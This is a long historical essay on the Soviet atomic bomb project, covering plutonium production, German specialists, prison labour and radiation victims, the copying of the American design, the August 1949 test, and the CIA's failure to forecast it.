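In February 1949 the separation plant sent its first concentrated plutonium to a third plant, which turned it into pure metal. The first piece weighed 8.7 grams. Shamberg dates it to 14 April 1949, and Diakov to 16 April. By early August the metal plant had finished the plutonium parts for the first Soviet bomb.

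Kurchatov had alternatives to this route, but none was ready in time. The Soviet gaseous diffusion plant did not produce highly enriched uranium until November 1949, more than two months after the bomb test, and an electromagnetic separation plant opened in late 1950. Heavy-water reactors were attractive because they needed 10 to 15 times less uranium than graphite ones. The government set up Laboratory No. 3 in December 1945 to develop them, but the laboratory did not complete its first experimental reactor until April 1949.

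### German specialists

The Soviet search for German scientists began before the war ended. Beria proposed it to Stalin in March 1945, and close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany, several of them dressed as NKVD colonels. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), Laboratory No. 2 was so small that the trip must have almost stopped its research for about two months.

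Most of the leading German nuclear physicists had already moved west, but about 200 specialists went to the Soviet Union, some willingly and some not. Shamberg lists 33 people with doctorates, 77 engineers and 80 laboratory assistants in this first group. By the end of 1948 there were about 300 specialists. The physicists Manfred von Ardenne and Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz ran institutes near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, that worked mainly on uranium enrichment. Other Germans studied reactors or the production of heavy water.

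None of the German scientists worked on the design or construction of the bomb. Soviet officials kept them apart from the most secret work and often had a second, entirely Soviet group study the same problem. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, written after most of the Germans had gone home in 1955, reports that the Soviet group could see the Germans' results but the Germans seldom saw the Soviet group's.

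Riehl's group made the most important German contribution to the first bomb. The CIA judged that in 1946 the Germans at Elektrostal had probably brought uranium metal production forward by 6 to 12 months. This saving cannot simply be added to the year that Kurchatov said the captured uranium had saved, because the F-1 reactor needed both the ore and a way of refining it, and would have had to wait for whichever came later. After the test, Riehl was the only German to be made a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

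The Germans' work on enrichment had little effect on the first bomb, which used plutonium. The CIA thought the barriers developed near Sukhumi were probably the second and third types that the Soviet diffusion plants adopted. It also argued that the Germans helped indirectly, by freeing Soviet scientists to work on weapons. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviet Union did not need German help to build a bomb but got one sooner because of it. That seems right for the 1949 test, mainly because of the Germans' work on uranium metal.

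### The workforce and the human cost

By 1951 the Soviet project involved over 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were mining or looking for it in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and the plants that made fissile material. Chernyshev gives a total of 63,208 for the same year, which must leave out most of the miners and builders.

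A large share of this workforce was forced to work. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy, said in 1989 that prisoners had worked at all the project's mines, plants and towns, and had put up the building for F-1 in Moscow. The first 10,000 prisoners arrived at Chelyabinsk-40 in 1946, and 20,376 were there by the end of 1947. The site's workforce, including military construction units, reached 45,000 in 1948. Many of the soldiers in those units had been prisoners of war in Germany, and the Soviet authorities distrusted them for it. Medvedev writes that nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war worked in the mines of East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1948.

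To protect secrecy, the Soviet authorities sent some prisoners to the Magadan region, in the far north-east, after they had finished their sentences. In December 1948 the interior ministry ordered that 2,000 prisoners released from building KB-11, the bomb laboratory at Sarov, go to a special camp there, where they could not tell anyone the laboratory's location. I. P. Samokhvalov, whom the police had arrested when he was 15, completed his sentence helping to build the plutonium works. In September 1949 guards put him on a train to the Pacific coast, and a ship then took him to the Magadan mines.

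Radiation harmed free workers as well. Medvedev cites official figures of 2,089 cases of radiation sickness among staff at the plutonium works in its early years, which exclude the prisoners and soldiers who built it. In 1951, workers at the separation plant still received an average annual dose about 30 times the limit in force when Medvedev was writing. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people, half of them girls and young women, received around 1,000 roentgens, a dose that would normally kill if it came all at once.

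Some of the harm came from ignorance, since doctors then knew little about the long-term effects of radiation. But the project's leaders also accepted dangers they understood, as the repair of January 1949 shows. Reviewing Arkadii Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Holloway (2004) observes that Kruglov, a veteran of the industry, never questions the need for haste. Yet Kruglov's account shows how haste led managers to neglect their workers' health and damage the environment.

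The separation plant discharged radioactive waste into the Techa river, and people downstream kept drinking the water and giving it to their livestock. Official reports later counted 124,000 people exposed along the river, 28,000 of them to high doses, and 935 cases of radiation sickness. The authorities moved about 8,000 people away, but not until 1955, because a warning would have revealed that the plant existed.

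## Designing, copying and testing the first Soviet bomb

While engineers in the Urals worked on the plutonium, a laboratory called KB-11 designed the bomb that would use it. Its chief designer, Yulii Khariton, had a detailed description of the American implosion bomb, which came largely from Klaus Fuchs. The project's leaders decided to copy that bomb before building one of their own design. Even so, KB-11 took until January 1949 to solve the design problems, because its staff had to repeat much of the American work.

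### KB-11 at Sarov

KB-11 began as a section of Laboratory No. 2. A decree of 9 April 1946 made it a design bureau for "jet engines", the code name for atomic bombs (*Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11*, 1946, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive). Pavel Zernov, until then a deputy minister for transport machinery, ran the bureau, and Khariton led the design. Khariton and Zeldovich had worked before the war at Semenov's Institute of Chemical Physics, and the decree also assigned most of that institute to theory, measurements and preparations for the test.

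Shamberg writes that Stalin wanted the bureau close to Moscow, but at least 400 kilometres away. A commission chose Sarov, a town of about 3,000 people with a small munitions factory and a former monastery that had since been an orphanage and a prison camp. According to Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, based on an interview with Khariton at 89, police troops had already ringed the site with barbed wire when Khariton arrived on 2 April. The government removed Sarov from maps and forbade residents to use its name for 40 years.

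A second decree, of 21 June 1946, set the bureau's timetable and gave it some unusual privileges. The decree, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), let the builders start without approved plans or cost estimates and charge whatever the work cost. Staff received three meals a day while the country still had ration cards. The bureau also got an aeroplane and two light aircraft, a library of up to 5,000 technical books, $5,000 for foreign publications and 1,000 metres of silk.

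Specialists were harder to supply. Chernyshev reports that KB-11 had 1,285 employees in 1947, of whom only 36 were researchers and 86 were engineers or technicians.

### The timetable and its delays

The June decree ordered two bombs. RDS-1 was to match the American plutonium bomb, and RDS-2 the uranium gun bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Khariton later wrote that one of Beria's generals devised the abbreviation, which stood for the Russian for "Stalin's jet engine". The table compares the plan for RDS-1 with what happened.

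| Stage of RDS-1 | Date set in June 1946 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General specification | 1 July 1946 | Khariton signed it that day |
| First laboratories at work | September to December 1946 | Spring 1947 |
| Design of the main components | 1 July 1947 | All design problems solved by January 1949 |
| Five models without plutonium | 1 September 1947 | Missed |
| Test on the ground | 1 January 1948 | 29 August 1949 |

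Khariton had ten days to write the specification, and he kept it very general. Goncharov and colleagues think the government could set such short deadlines, and start design work before the laboratories existed, only because it had the American designs.

The design work fell behind first. In February 1948 a new decree moved the deadline for RDS-1 to 1 March 1949 because the main components were late. It attributed the delay to their novelty and to unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. KB-11 had also started late, opening its laboratories in the spring of 1947, only a few months before the component designs were due.

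Even with a finished design, KB-11 could not have tested a bomb in January 1948, because it would have had no plutonium. The production reactor did not start until June of that year.

The test was delayed from March to August 1949 mainly because the plutonium was not ready. KB-11 had solved its design problems by January, but the separation plant had only just started work, and the reactor then stood idle for about nine weeks. The plutonium parts were ready in early August, and the test followed within the month. KB-11 spent the intervening months on a large programme of trials, so some other components may not have been ready in March either.

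The Soviet project could therefore have spent somewhat longer on the design without delaying the test. A stolen description brought the test forward only if the design would otherwise have been finished after the plutonium was ready.

The Soviets never tested the uranium bomb. The February decree set a deadline of 1 December 1949, but the diffusion plant did not produce its first highly enriched uranium until that November. KB-11 checked the design but took it no further, and the project later reused the bomb's name, RDS-2, for a different bomb.

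### Why the Soviet Union copied the American bomb

Khariton did not publicly explain the decision until the early 1990s, when former intelligence officers were claiming much of the credit for the bomb. He and Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*. Khariton was open about the copying. He told Higgins that relations with the United States were getting worse and that the Soviet project had the plan of a bomb that had already worked. In a 1992 interview with a Russian newspaper, he said that any other course would have been "inadmissible" at the time because a country with atomic weapons could dictate political terms.

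Khariton had reason to fear a failed test. Veterans of the project said Beria kept a list of its participants, grouped by importance. If the bomb worked, the leading group would become Heroes of Socialist Labour and the next would receive the Order of Lenin. If it failed, Beria would have the first group shot and the second imprisoned for 25 years. Khariton and Smirnov repeated this story from people who had heard conversations about the list, so it is hearsay, but Khariton's own fear was real. He told Higgins that he and his colleagues thought another secret team might be ready to replace them.

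Beria could also be practical. When a commission came to Sarov to arrest the head of a laboratory, Khariton telephoned Beria and said the man was useful. Beria asked whether he was very useful, then told the commission to leave him alone.

Khariton may have had little choice about copying. Shamberg writes that Stalin and his aides doubted whether Soviet scientists could create their own bomb and wanted them to use the American design. But Khariton's reasons for copying also make sense. An untried design could fail because of a flawed idea or a badly made part, and it might be hard to tell which after a failed test. With a proven design, only the workmanship was in doubt.

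Accounts differ on when the decision to copy the American design was made. Khariton and Smirnov wrote, in a passage Shamberg translates, that it came after specialists at Sarov had established, through a great deal of experiment and calculation, that the description was genuine. Goncharov and colleagues date the decision to 1946, and the documents support them. The June decree already ordered equivalents of the two American bombs. Khariton's specification of 1 July described a bomb that resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, and KB-11 had no working laboratories until the following spring. The leaders seem to have chosen the design before having it checked.

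Khariton also recalled that Soviet physicists were already working on their own bomb in 1945 and did not want to put it aside. This work cannot have gone very far, since he and Smirnov wrote that experiments on an alternative design began only in the spring of 1948. They added that copying the American bomb had slowed work on the Soviet design for a time.

### The work that KB-11 had to repeat

The stolen drawings showed the finished American bomb but came without all the calculations behind them. Khariton remembered a cross-section of the bomb as particularly helpful, but he told Higgins, "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," to be sure that the material was not disinformation. His staff would have had to do much of this work even if they had trusted the drawings, because a drawing of a part does not explain how to make it or how to tell whether it is good enough.

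Much of the effort went into explosives, because nobody in the Soviet Union had yet produced the even pressure that implosion needs. By Chernyshev's count, KB-11's staff set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing RDS-1, in dozens of trials that used about a ton each and hundreds of smaller ones. They began with scale models and went on to full-sized mock-ups with a substitute for the plutonium.

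The June decree had divided the electrical and mechanical work among several organisations. One munitions institute worked on detonators and their power supply, and another on the device that would set off the bomb at the right height. A design bureau made the casing. Shamberg writes that the designers had intelligence on the bomb's nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. If Shamberg is right, Oscar Seborer, whose group at Los Alamos had developed the firing circuits, either passed on nothing about them or passed on information that never reached Sarov.

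The metallurgists had to learn to work with plutonium before it was available in usable amounts. Andrei Bochvar's institute in Moscow developed the method of making the pure metal, which the Smyth Report had not covered. According to Shamberg, the designers settled in July 1948 how much plutonium the bomb would need. The plant in the Urals did not produce its first small piece of pure plutonium until April 1949, so the designers must have relied on calculation and on experiments with much smaller samples.

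Because an implosion lasts only a tiny fraction of a second, KB-11 and the Institute of Chemical Physics also had to develop new instruments to record what happened inside one. Other groups measured how metals behave under extreme pressure, and Georgii Flerov led the research on critical mass.

Meanwhile, theorists led by Zeldovich calculated how much energy the bomb would release, with help from Lev Landau's group at Kapitsa's former institute. Chernyshev explains that they got satisfactory results by using average values, such as a single average energy for all the neutrons. This made the calculations manageable without electronic computers, but the method was inadequate for the hydrogen bomb a few years later.

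Only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew that the design came from an American bomb. Khariton gave the rest general instructions, and they justified each choice of component with their own calculations and experiments. Most of them did not learn until the 1990s that they had been following an American design. Their ignorance probably made their checks more reliable, because they could not be tempted to reach an answer they didn't know, although Khariton, who did know it, decided which questions they investigated.

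The secrecy extended far beyond the American connection. Official papers called explosives "diesel fuel" and detonators "spark plugs", and groups in neighbouring rooms did not know what each other was making. Khariton and Smirnov told a story about a manager in KB-11's design department in August 1953, just after the prime minister had announced that the country had a hydrogen bomb. The manager was leaning on that bomb, shortly before its test, when he marvelled to his colleagues that another centre must have built one without their knowing.

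### The test of 29 August 1949

The army's test site lay on a dry plain about 170 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Construction began in 1947 and took two years. Builders laid out a circle 20 kilometres across around a metal tower. To test the bomb's effects, they filled the circle with houses, a stretch of railway with a bridge, shafts that imitated a metro, 53 aircraft, 53 artillery pieces, 25 tanks and self-propelled guns, and more than 1,500 animals. Automatic instruments in 44 structures recorded the results.

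Beria arrived on 26 August. The team finished the final assembly at three in the morning on 29 August, raised the bomb on to the tower, and detonated it at seven. Beria embraced Kurchatov at the command post and told him it would have been a great misfortune if the bomb had not worked.

Shamberg also writes, citing two popular Russian books, that Beria immediately telephoned Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist at another observation post. Meshcheryakov had watched an American atomic test in the Pacific in 1946 as an invited guest. Beria wanted to know whether the two explosions looked the same and whether Kurchatov was bluffing, and reported to Stalin only after Meshcheryakov reassured him. These sources are not strong, but the story fits Beria's earlier distrust of the intelligence reports.

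The next day Beria and Kurchatov sent Stalin a handwritten report that put the explosion at no less than 10,000 tons of TNT. Chernyshev gives the bomb's force as 22 kilotons, and that of the Nagasaki bomb, which it copied, as 21. The Soviet government did not announce the test, but an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from it within a week.

Stalin had promised rewards, and Khariton received a million roubles, a car, a mansion, a country house and free travel within the Soviet Union for his family. He and other leading figures also won the right to educate their children at any Soviet institution. Education was already free, but Shamberg, who knew people who used this right, explains that Jewish scientists on the project had asked for it at a time when universities were turning away almost all Jewish applicants. Chernyshev counts 36 people who became Heroes of Socialist Labour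 for their part in the bomb. Only seven of them worked at KB-11, which suggests how much of the project lay outside bomb design.

The test ended the American monopoly, but the Soviet Union had hardly any bombs. The United States had 235 in 1949, by Chernyshev's count. In March of that year, the Soviet government had ordered a plant at KB-11 to make 20 bombs a year. Workers there completed the first production copies in 1950, then took them apart and stored them on site instead of delivering them to the armed forces. Khariton suggested to Higgins that a plutonium shortage had left the country with no bombs until 1951, though he may have meant only bombs ready for use.

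### The Soviet design of 1951

Soviet scientists had kept working on their own design alongside the copy. In 1949 Zeldovich and three colleagues, Lev Altshuler, Yevgenii Zababakhin and Konstantin Krupnikov, reported calculations and experiments showing that the Soviet design would be better than the American one. The Soviet Union tested it on 24 September 1951 under the reused name RDS-2. According to Khariton and Smirnov, the new bomb weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. The usual figure for its yield is about 38 kilotons, 1.7 times that of RDS-1.

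Shamberg describes the 1951 bomb as a uranium weapon. Goncharov and colleagues, who were helping to prepare the official records for publication, identify it as an improved plutonium implosion bomb, and Chernyshev says that enriched uranium first appeared in RDS-3, which the Soviet Union tested later that year. The last two accounts are more likely to be right because they come from specialists with access to the project's archives. If so, the improvement came from a better design of the same type of bomb, not from a new fissile material.

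The 1951 test is good evidence that Soviet physicists could by then design a better bomb than the American one of 1945. It is weaker evidence of what they could have done in 1946, because they had spent the years in between finding out why the American bomb worked, and had built up their laboratories and instruments in the process. Fuchs had also told Moscow in September 1945 about American ideas for improved bombs, so the 1951 design may have owed something to him too.

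## American forecasts of a Soviet bomb and its detection in September 1949

On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. American scientists had made much better forecasts in 1944 and 1945, when they had even less information about the Soviet project.

### Forecasts of 1944 and 1945

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to keep the bomb to themselves and to go on developing it together after the war. Roosevelt did not tell Vannevar Bush, who helped direct war research, but Bush guessed his intentions when they met a few days later. On 30 September, Bush and James Conant, a chemist who also helped direct the research, sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a memorandum on the subject. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, cites historians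 who think Bush and Conant wrote it to persuade senior officials that an Anglo-American monopoly could not last. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, the two men thought the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with the right to inspect every country's plants, but the proposal never reached Roosevelt.

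Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, Glenn Seaborg and their chairman, the physicist James Franck, reported to the War Department on 11 June 1945. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the weapon. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

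The committee considered three things that might protect the American lead and rejected each of them:

- **Secrecy.** Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. In peacetime the project's own scientists would also scatter to universities and continue with closely related research.
- **Control of uranium.** Western countries held the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land. The chance that it had no large reserves was too small to rely on.
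- **Industrial strength.** This would give the United States more and better bombs, but it would not stop a rival from building some.

General Groves disagreed, maintaining in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. That December he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for his listeners' grandchildren. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, attributes his estimate to doubts about Soviet industry. Groves knew how much manufacturing the bomb had required, and American industrialists had told him that the Soviet Union lacked the necessary infrastructure. Truman reportedly thought that the Soviets would never build a bomb.

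Stimson's estimate of four to twenty years for a Soviet bomb covered nearly all of these opinions. He gave it in a letter to Truman of 11 September 1945, published as *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*. He thought the exact figure mattered less than whether the Soviet Union would by then be a willing partner.

Scientists' forecasts were generally closer to Bush's than to Groves's. Time's *International Heads Up* quoted an American forecast of two to five years, based on the three years the United States had needed to take the bomb from the laboratory to the battlefield.

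### The CIA's estimates

From 1946, the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became the CIA's main analytical office, was responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an article in the agency's own journal, Steury (2005) finds that ORE's forecasts became more precise but less accurate.

ORE first estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in a single paragraph of a paper on Soviet weapons, dated 31 October 1946. It expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but its analysts warned that any such projection was at best "educated guesswork". By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain that it could not before 1951.

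In July 1948 the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a revised forecast of when the Soviets would have a bomb. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter 1948) called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. It added that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This claim was plausible, since the project was well behind its original schedule, but it must have made a late date seem more likely.

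On 1 July 1949, a committee from the CIA, the State Department, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) repeated both dates. The AEC was the civilian agency that had run the American programme since 1947. In a covering note, a State Department official wrote that reliable intelligence had for the first time replaced some of the guesswork. The committee had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, and signs of a finished chemical plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium. It had not heard even a rumour that the Soviets had graphite pure enough for a reactor. It judged that if they were relying on heavy-water reactors alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951.

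The intelligence about the chemical plant was correct and should have been alarming. The official suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, but their first production reactor, which used graphite, had started a year earlier.

The table compares the forecasts with the date of the test, 29 August 1949. The Franck committee's forecast of three or four years is counted from the bombing of Hiroshima.

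| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Date forecast for a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | September 1947 to September 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| June 1945 | Franck committee | August 1948 to August 1949 | 0 to 1 year too early |
| 1945 | Groves | About 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| September 1945 | Stimson | 1949 to 1965 | 0 to 16 years too late |
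| October 1946 | ORE | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| December 1947 | ORE | Probably not before 1953 | More than 3 years too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years too late; 10 months at the earliest date |
| July 1949 | Joint committee | Mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | The same |

British intelligence made a more accurate forecast than the CIA. According to Steury, its Joint Intelligence Committee predicted a Soviet bomb by January 1951, because it also believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

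### Why the CIA was wrong

The CIA's main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Its analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and believed that Western purchases and export controls had closed off other supplies. They expected the shortage to cancel out whatever the Soviets gained from German scientists or espionage.

They had good evidence to the contrary. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his factory had begun making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for turning uranium ore into metal, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. In mid-1947 a source in the factory supplied shipping papers for three railway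 wagons bound for Elektrostal, where Western intelligence already knew that Nikolaus Riehl's group was processing uranium. The CIA tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was suitable.

The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts acknowledged in their report of 1 June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they calculated that Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, and concluded that it was going badly. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly former physicists and engineers, were uncomfortable with reports from secret sources and trusted geology because it looked like hard data.

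American estimates of Soviet uranium do not explain why the forecast stayed the same in 1948 and 1949. By July 1948 the CIA had concluded that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought, but it raised only its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make. A year later the joint committee estimated that the Soviet Union had accumulated at least 1,325 tons of uranium oxide. That would yield over 1,100 tons of metal, and the first Soviet production reactor needed about 150. The committee therefore no longer had a good reason to think that a shortage of ore would delay the first bomb until 1953.

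Steury also blames the CIA for using the American project as a timetable, because the Soviets, unlike the Americans, had stolen secrets and knew that a bomb would work. His criticism is reasonable in principle, but the American timetable closely fitted the Soviet project. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one Fermi had started in December 1942. The United States had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb test, so at the same speed the Soviets would test a bomb in January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". In fact Kurchatov had started his reactor in December 1946, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later.

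If the CIA had known when Kurchatov's reactor started, it could have used the American timetable to predict the Soviet test to within about a month. Even without that information, its worst-case forecast was only four months late. Most of the error in the 1953 date came from assuming that the Soviets would be much slower than the Americans.

The CIA did not know about the reactor because it had no source inside the Soviet project. Its analysts had hoped to follow the work through published papers, but by March 1948 the agency's officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. A few German physicists talked after returning from job interviews in the Soviet Union, but Soviet security then stopped such visits. After that, Western intelligence relied mostly on censored letters that Germans working there sent to their families. The letters helped analysts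 work out where the Germans were, but analysts learned little from them about the Germans' progress. Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation, notes that American intelligence had correctly judged in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. But Allied armies were then advancing into German-held territory, and American investigators could follow them and capture the scientists.

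The CIA's organisation made matters worse. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and a possible communist election victory in Italy seemed more urgent. Months before the test, a committee investigating ORE had criticised its poor coordination of scientific intelligence. On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure", which he blamed on uranium estimates based entirely on geological reasoning. The government abolished ORE late in 1950.

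The forecasters' ignorance of the spying mattered less. Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on the test for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, thinks espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. If so, without it they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still at least a year and a half before the forecast date of mid-1953. The Franck committee also knew nothing of Fuchs or Hall, yet its upper estimate of four years was almost exactly right.

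The scientists were partly lucky. They had no more evidence about Soviet factories than Groves had, and their forecast left out both the early shortage of uranium, which delayed the Soviet bomb, and the stolen design, which hastened it. But they also reasoned better about industry, expecting America's to give it more bombs, whereas Groves expected the limits of Soviet industry to prevent even one. Critics of the long estimates pointed out at the time that another great power, knowing a bomb was possible, would hardly need 20 or 30 years to repeat what the United States had done in a few.

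### How the United States found the test

An atomic explosion near the ground sends radioactive particles high into the air, and winds can carry them thousands of kilometres. During and after the war, American scientists studied how to detect these particles and an explosion's sound and ground tremors. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Air Forces to watch for foreign tests. Lewis Strauss, a member of the AEC, had pressed for such a system because he wanted to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor".

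The Air Force set up a secret office, AFOAT-1, to run the detection program. Its temporary network did not operate routinely until the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test. If KB-11 had tested its bomb by January 1948, as Moscow originally planned, the United States might well have missed it.

On 3 September 1949 a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather research, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, carrying filters to collect dust from the air. Technicians put the filters under a large Geiger counter and found radioactivity. This was the detection network's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

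AFOAT-1 therefore looked for independent evidence. It sent out more aircraft and gave the samples to Tracerlab, a private company, and to Roderick Spence's group at Los Alamos. The US Navy had been secretly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April to check for fallout, and its chemists found fission products in it too. American officials also warned London that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland. The next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September, so the Royal Air Force sent up special flights, which found more traces.

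The chemists could date the explosion because fission produces radioactive isotopes that decay at different known rates, so the proportions left in a sample show how long ago fission took place. Spence's group concluded that most of the radioactivity came from fission products a month old or less. Weather Bureau staff separately traced the winds backwards and put the explosion between 27 and 29 August. AFOAT-1 concluded from the debris that the bomb had used plutonium, which ruled out a simple uranium gun bomb.

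Truman received the first hint on 9 September when, according to Foreign Policy (2019), Hillenkoetter reported abnormal radioactive contamination over the North Pacific and listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause. Outside experts, including Bush and Oppenheimer, then reviewed the evidence and supported AFOAT-1's conclusion in a letter of 20 September. That day ORE issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. ORE's analysts had so little to do with scientific intelligence that they did not take the discovery into account.

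Truman announced on 23 September that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union in recent weeks, but he did not give a date or explain how the United States knew. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know the Americans could detect the test and had kept it quiet to avoid giving them a reason to speed up their own work. The Soviet government replied without confirming a test and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. Spies in the British embassy in Washington later told the Soviets how the Americans had detected the explosion.

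Hillenkoetter defended the CIA before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October. He said its estimate had been wrong by only a few months, which was roughly true of the earliest possible date, mid-1950. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the later date that the CIA had called most probable, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have stumbled on the best method without help, and Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was very good. Less than four months later, British police arrested Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

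### The lead after the monopoly

The United States kept a very large lead in atomic weapons after the Soviet test. The table gives the number in each country's stockpile. The American figures are declassified government totals, and the Soviet ones are rough estimates by Western researchers.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
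| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

Chernyshev's count of 235 American bombs in 1949 is higher, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. Between 1949 and 1955 the American lead grew from about 170 weapons to more than 2,200, though the ratio fell to 12 to 1. The Franck committee had been far too pessimistic in expecting other countries to draw even in eight or ten years. The CIA had been too optimistic. In 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that the Soviet Union would have at most 50 bombs in 1955, about a quarter of the later estimate.

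The stockpile figures also overstate what the Soviet Union could have used in a war. Burr counts only a handful of deliverable Soviet weapons at the end of 1951, and dates production in quantity from 1953. US Air Force intelligence calculated in October 1949 that the main Soviet bomber, the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, could reach the north-western United States and return. To hit the main cities and factories further east, its crew would have had to fly one way, because the Soviet Union could not yet refuel aircraft in flight. The United States could send its bombers from bases much closer to their targets, in Britain and elsewhere.

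The October estimate also wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union already had bombs for its aircraft to carry. American intelligence, which had expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came, was now overestimating the Soviet Union's usable nuclear force.

Even a few Soviet bombs could matter a great deal. The Franck committee had warned in 1945 that a larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack and might even tempt a weaker rival to strike first. The Soviet Union could not have attacked most of the United States this way in 1949, but American planners now had to prepare for a time when it could.

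### The American response

American policymakers had assumed that the monopoly would last much longer. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion, was originally a plan for perhaps 15 years of watchful restraint. The plan was based on the assumption that the Soviets were about a decade from a usable atomic weapon, so the United States could rely mainly on diplomacy and economic aid.

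In October 1949 Truman approved a large expansion of the plants that made fissile material. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. He also ordered a review of national strategy, which led to NSC-68, an April 1950 report that called for a huge increase in military spending to offset the Soviet bomb. The communist victory in China had also alarmed Washington. Truman approved the report's programme only after North Korea invaded the South in June.

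The Soviet bomb may also have contributed to that invasion. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-Sung's plan to attack, and quotes the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov's view that Stalin had become more confident of the communist bloc's strength. Any such effect was political, since Stalin had almost no bombs to use.

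## How the spies were found and how clearance was reformed

Army security officers at Los Alamos opened mail and listened to telephone calls but, as Wellerstein points out, they caught no spies there. A defector, decrypted cables, confessions and an FBI informant later exposed the atomic spies. The American and British governments also changed how they cleared people for secret work, making several of the main changes before they knew about Fuchs.

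### Wartime vetting

The Manhattan Project had a large security organisation, with eleven branch offices between New York and Pasadena, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Its officers ran a routine check on each employee and investigated further if the check raised doubts or produced too little information. But Groves thought that finishing the bomb quickly mattered most, so project leaders weighed the risk of employing someone against what that person could contribute.

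The best-known exception was Oppenheimer. He had given money to communist-supported causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former communists. In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the Communist Party. In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what the files contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves admitted four years later that no agency concerned only with military security would have cleared him.

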